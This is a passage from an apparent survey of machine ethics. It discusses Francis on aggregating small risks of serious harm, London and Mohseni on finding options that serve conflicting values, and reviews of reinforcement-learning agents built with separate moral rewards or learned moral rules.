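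Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts limited aggregation and asks how it should handle risk. In his main case, there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, and 100 Texans will certainly die unless rescued. A rescuer can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans, but not both. Removing the risk prevents 800 deaths on average, so simply adding up expected deaths favours helping the New Yorkers.

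Under other rules, the choice depends on the order of the calculation. If we square the severity of a death and then multiply by its probability, the New Yorkers' total is 8,000,000 × 10,000 × 0.0001, or eight million, against one million for the Texans. If we first reduce each New Yorker's harm to its expected size of 0.01 and then square it, the New Yorkers' total is 800, and the Texans' total is larger.

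The same question arises for limited aggregation. On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's claim is their expected harm before the outcome is known. A New Yorker's claim of 0.01 is far less than half of a Texan's 100, so it doesn't count, and the rescuer saves the Texans. Francis thinks this can't be right in general. Suppose the rescuer can either save one Californian, Ted, or stop a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's claim is still 0.01, so on the *ex ante* view the rescuer saves Ted and lets 800 people die.

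On the main rival view, the *ex post* view, it matters whether somebody will be gravely harmed, even if nobody knows who. Francis objects to this view with an example of a lottery with 100 million tickets, one of which is fatal. The rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. We can give each broken finger a severity of 10.

| Who enters the lottery | Expected harm to each entrant | Do the broken fingers count? |
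|---|---|---|
| Ted, with 99 million tickets | 99 | No |
| Bill, with one ticket | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 99 million people, with one ticket each | 0.000001 | Yes, according to Francis |

An *ex post* view treats the last case like Ted's, because in both there is a 99% chance that someone will die. But the fingers can clearly be weighed against Bill's tiny risk, and each of the 99 million people faces the same risk as Bill. Francis argues that a person's claim can't become stronger merely because others have similar claims. Those who reject full aggregation usually insist on comparing people one at a time, so they should find this principle hard to give up.

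His own proposal separates roles that are usually combined in a claim's "strength". How much a claim adds to the total, and whether it can stop other claims from counting, depend on the person's expected harm. Whether it still counts against stronger claims depends on the worst that could happen to the person. The New Yorkers could die, so their claims count against the Texans'. Their total is 8,000,000 × 0.01, or 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, so the rescuer removes the risk to the New Yorkers.

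The drawback of Francis's view is that trivial harms can outweigh a death. Suppose one of about 40 million Californians, chosen at random, will die unless we allow every Texan to have a migraine. Each Californian's expected harm is too small to stop the migraines from counting, so with enough Texans, under Francis's view we should prevent the migraines rather than the death. Horton finds it bizarre to accept this trade only when we don't know who will die.

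Francis replies that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint that nobody in the lottery has. He also points to in-flight entertainment screens, which make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015, so if pollution is proportional to spending, making these screens causes 100 to 330 deaths a year. Yet it is far from obvious that we should stop. The case for stopping would seem stronger if production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. Francis admits that the estimate is rough, and the example shows only that many people see a difference between the two cases, not that the difference is morally important.

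A further problem is that the right choice seems to depend on how people are described, even when the facts are the same. This would matter for any system that reads descriptions of people. In another of Francis's cases, a virus will kill Superman, who is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne with equal probability. Everyone else in the city will suffer a lesser harm, say of severity 40. If the description lists Clark and Bruce, each has an expected harm of 50, and the lesser harms count because 40 is more than half of that. If it lists Superman, he faces certain death, a harm of 100, and the lesser harms don't count. Francis proposes describing people so that their listed risks match what they themselves believe they face. This works if everyone has the same information, but Superman knows who he is and the rescuer doesn't, and Francis leaves such cases open.

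### Looking for a better option

When two values conflict, a system can also look for an option that serves both. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model an agent that examines its options in more detail before choosing. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind.

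The same can happen with two values in one person's decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient about a grim diagnosis, and scores the options like this:

| Option | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 4 | 6 |
| Tell the patient | 9 | 4 |
| – by letter | 9 | 1 |
| – in person, with time for questions | 9 | 7 |

At first the doctor sees only the top two rows. A weighted sum favours silence if compassion has more than five-sevenths of the weight, and telling if it has less, so a doctor who is unsure of the weights cannot choose. Once the doctor separates telling in person from telling by letter, telling in person beats silence on both values and beats the letter on compassion, so the weights no longer matter.

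London and Mohseni's theorem gives conditions under which this can happen. The agent's current score for an option on each value must equal the average score it expects after looking more closely. This holds for the doctor if the two ways of telling are equally likely, since 1 and 7 average 4. The agent must also consider it possible that one of the more detailed options will be best on every value, and its beliefs must cover a whole region of such results, not just isolated points. London and Mohseni prove that the agent will then find such an option "with positive probability".

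That is a weak guarantee, because a positive probability could be one in a billion. It also follows almost directly from the second condition, which is that the agent gives some probability to finding an option that is best on every value. The probability describes the agent's beliefs, and the paper offers no experiment to show how often people or AI systems find such an option.

A more substantial theorem in the same paper is about an agent with a single scale. The agent can expect to gain from looking more closely at its favourite option if looking loses it nothing and might reveal a difference between two versions of that option, because it can then pick the better version instead of accepting the average. If each further look loses the agent some value and the expected gains keep shrinking, it should stop when the next expected gain would be smaller than the loss.

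The method suits chatbots because they can usually write another reply. It is little help when the options are fixed. For example, a single dose of medicine can't both save a dying person and spare a thousand people from paraplegia, however the choice is described.

### Separate moral rewards

Knoks and Slavkovik review a series of papers in which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues build agents with a separate reward function for each value. The designer puts the values in a strict order. One value, "achievement", stands for the agent's own task and may never come first. The agent learns to do as well as possible on the top value, then on the next, and so on. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues support the design with proofs and experiments.

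Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single moral reward, but they object that the order is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also note that if achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value to complete its task.

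Knoks and Slavkovik are more critical of an agent that Noothigattu and other colleagues built to play the video game *Pac-Man* without eating ghosts. It learns one policy for scoring points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a third component decides which policy to follow at each moment. The agent did well in the game without eating ghosts, and changing one setting made it eat more ghosts and score more points. The researchers therefore showed that they could change its behaviour, but the rewards learned from the demonstrations included small positive values for eating dots as well as a penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this mixes the aims of the game with morality, so there is no separate moral standard for judging the agent.

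*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses rules instead of a fixed order of rewards. Its simulated agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge. The agent may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people who have fallen in and will drown without help. It learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off", and it learns which rule takes priority when it can't follow both.

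The agent learns from a simulated judge, a simple program that corrects its mistakes. Separate parts of the system then carry out the duties. One can block forbidden moves, and another has learned by trial and error how to perform a rescue. The designer can therefore improve the rescue skill without changing the moral rules.

In Dargasz's tests, the agent learned the rules from the corrections and acted on them. She also compared it with an agent trained on several rewards, in the style of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. She considers the results promising for her design, though the experiments also revealed limitations. One weakness she discusses is that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. That matters for the dilemmas in the first table, because a rule that applies whenever someone is in the water applies equally to one person and to five. If the agent could reach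 only one of two groups, it would need another rule to compare them.
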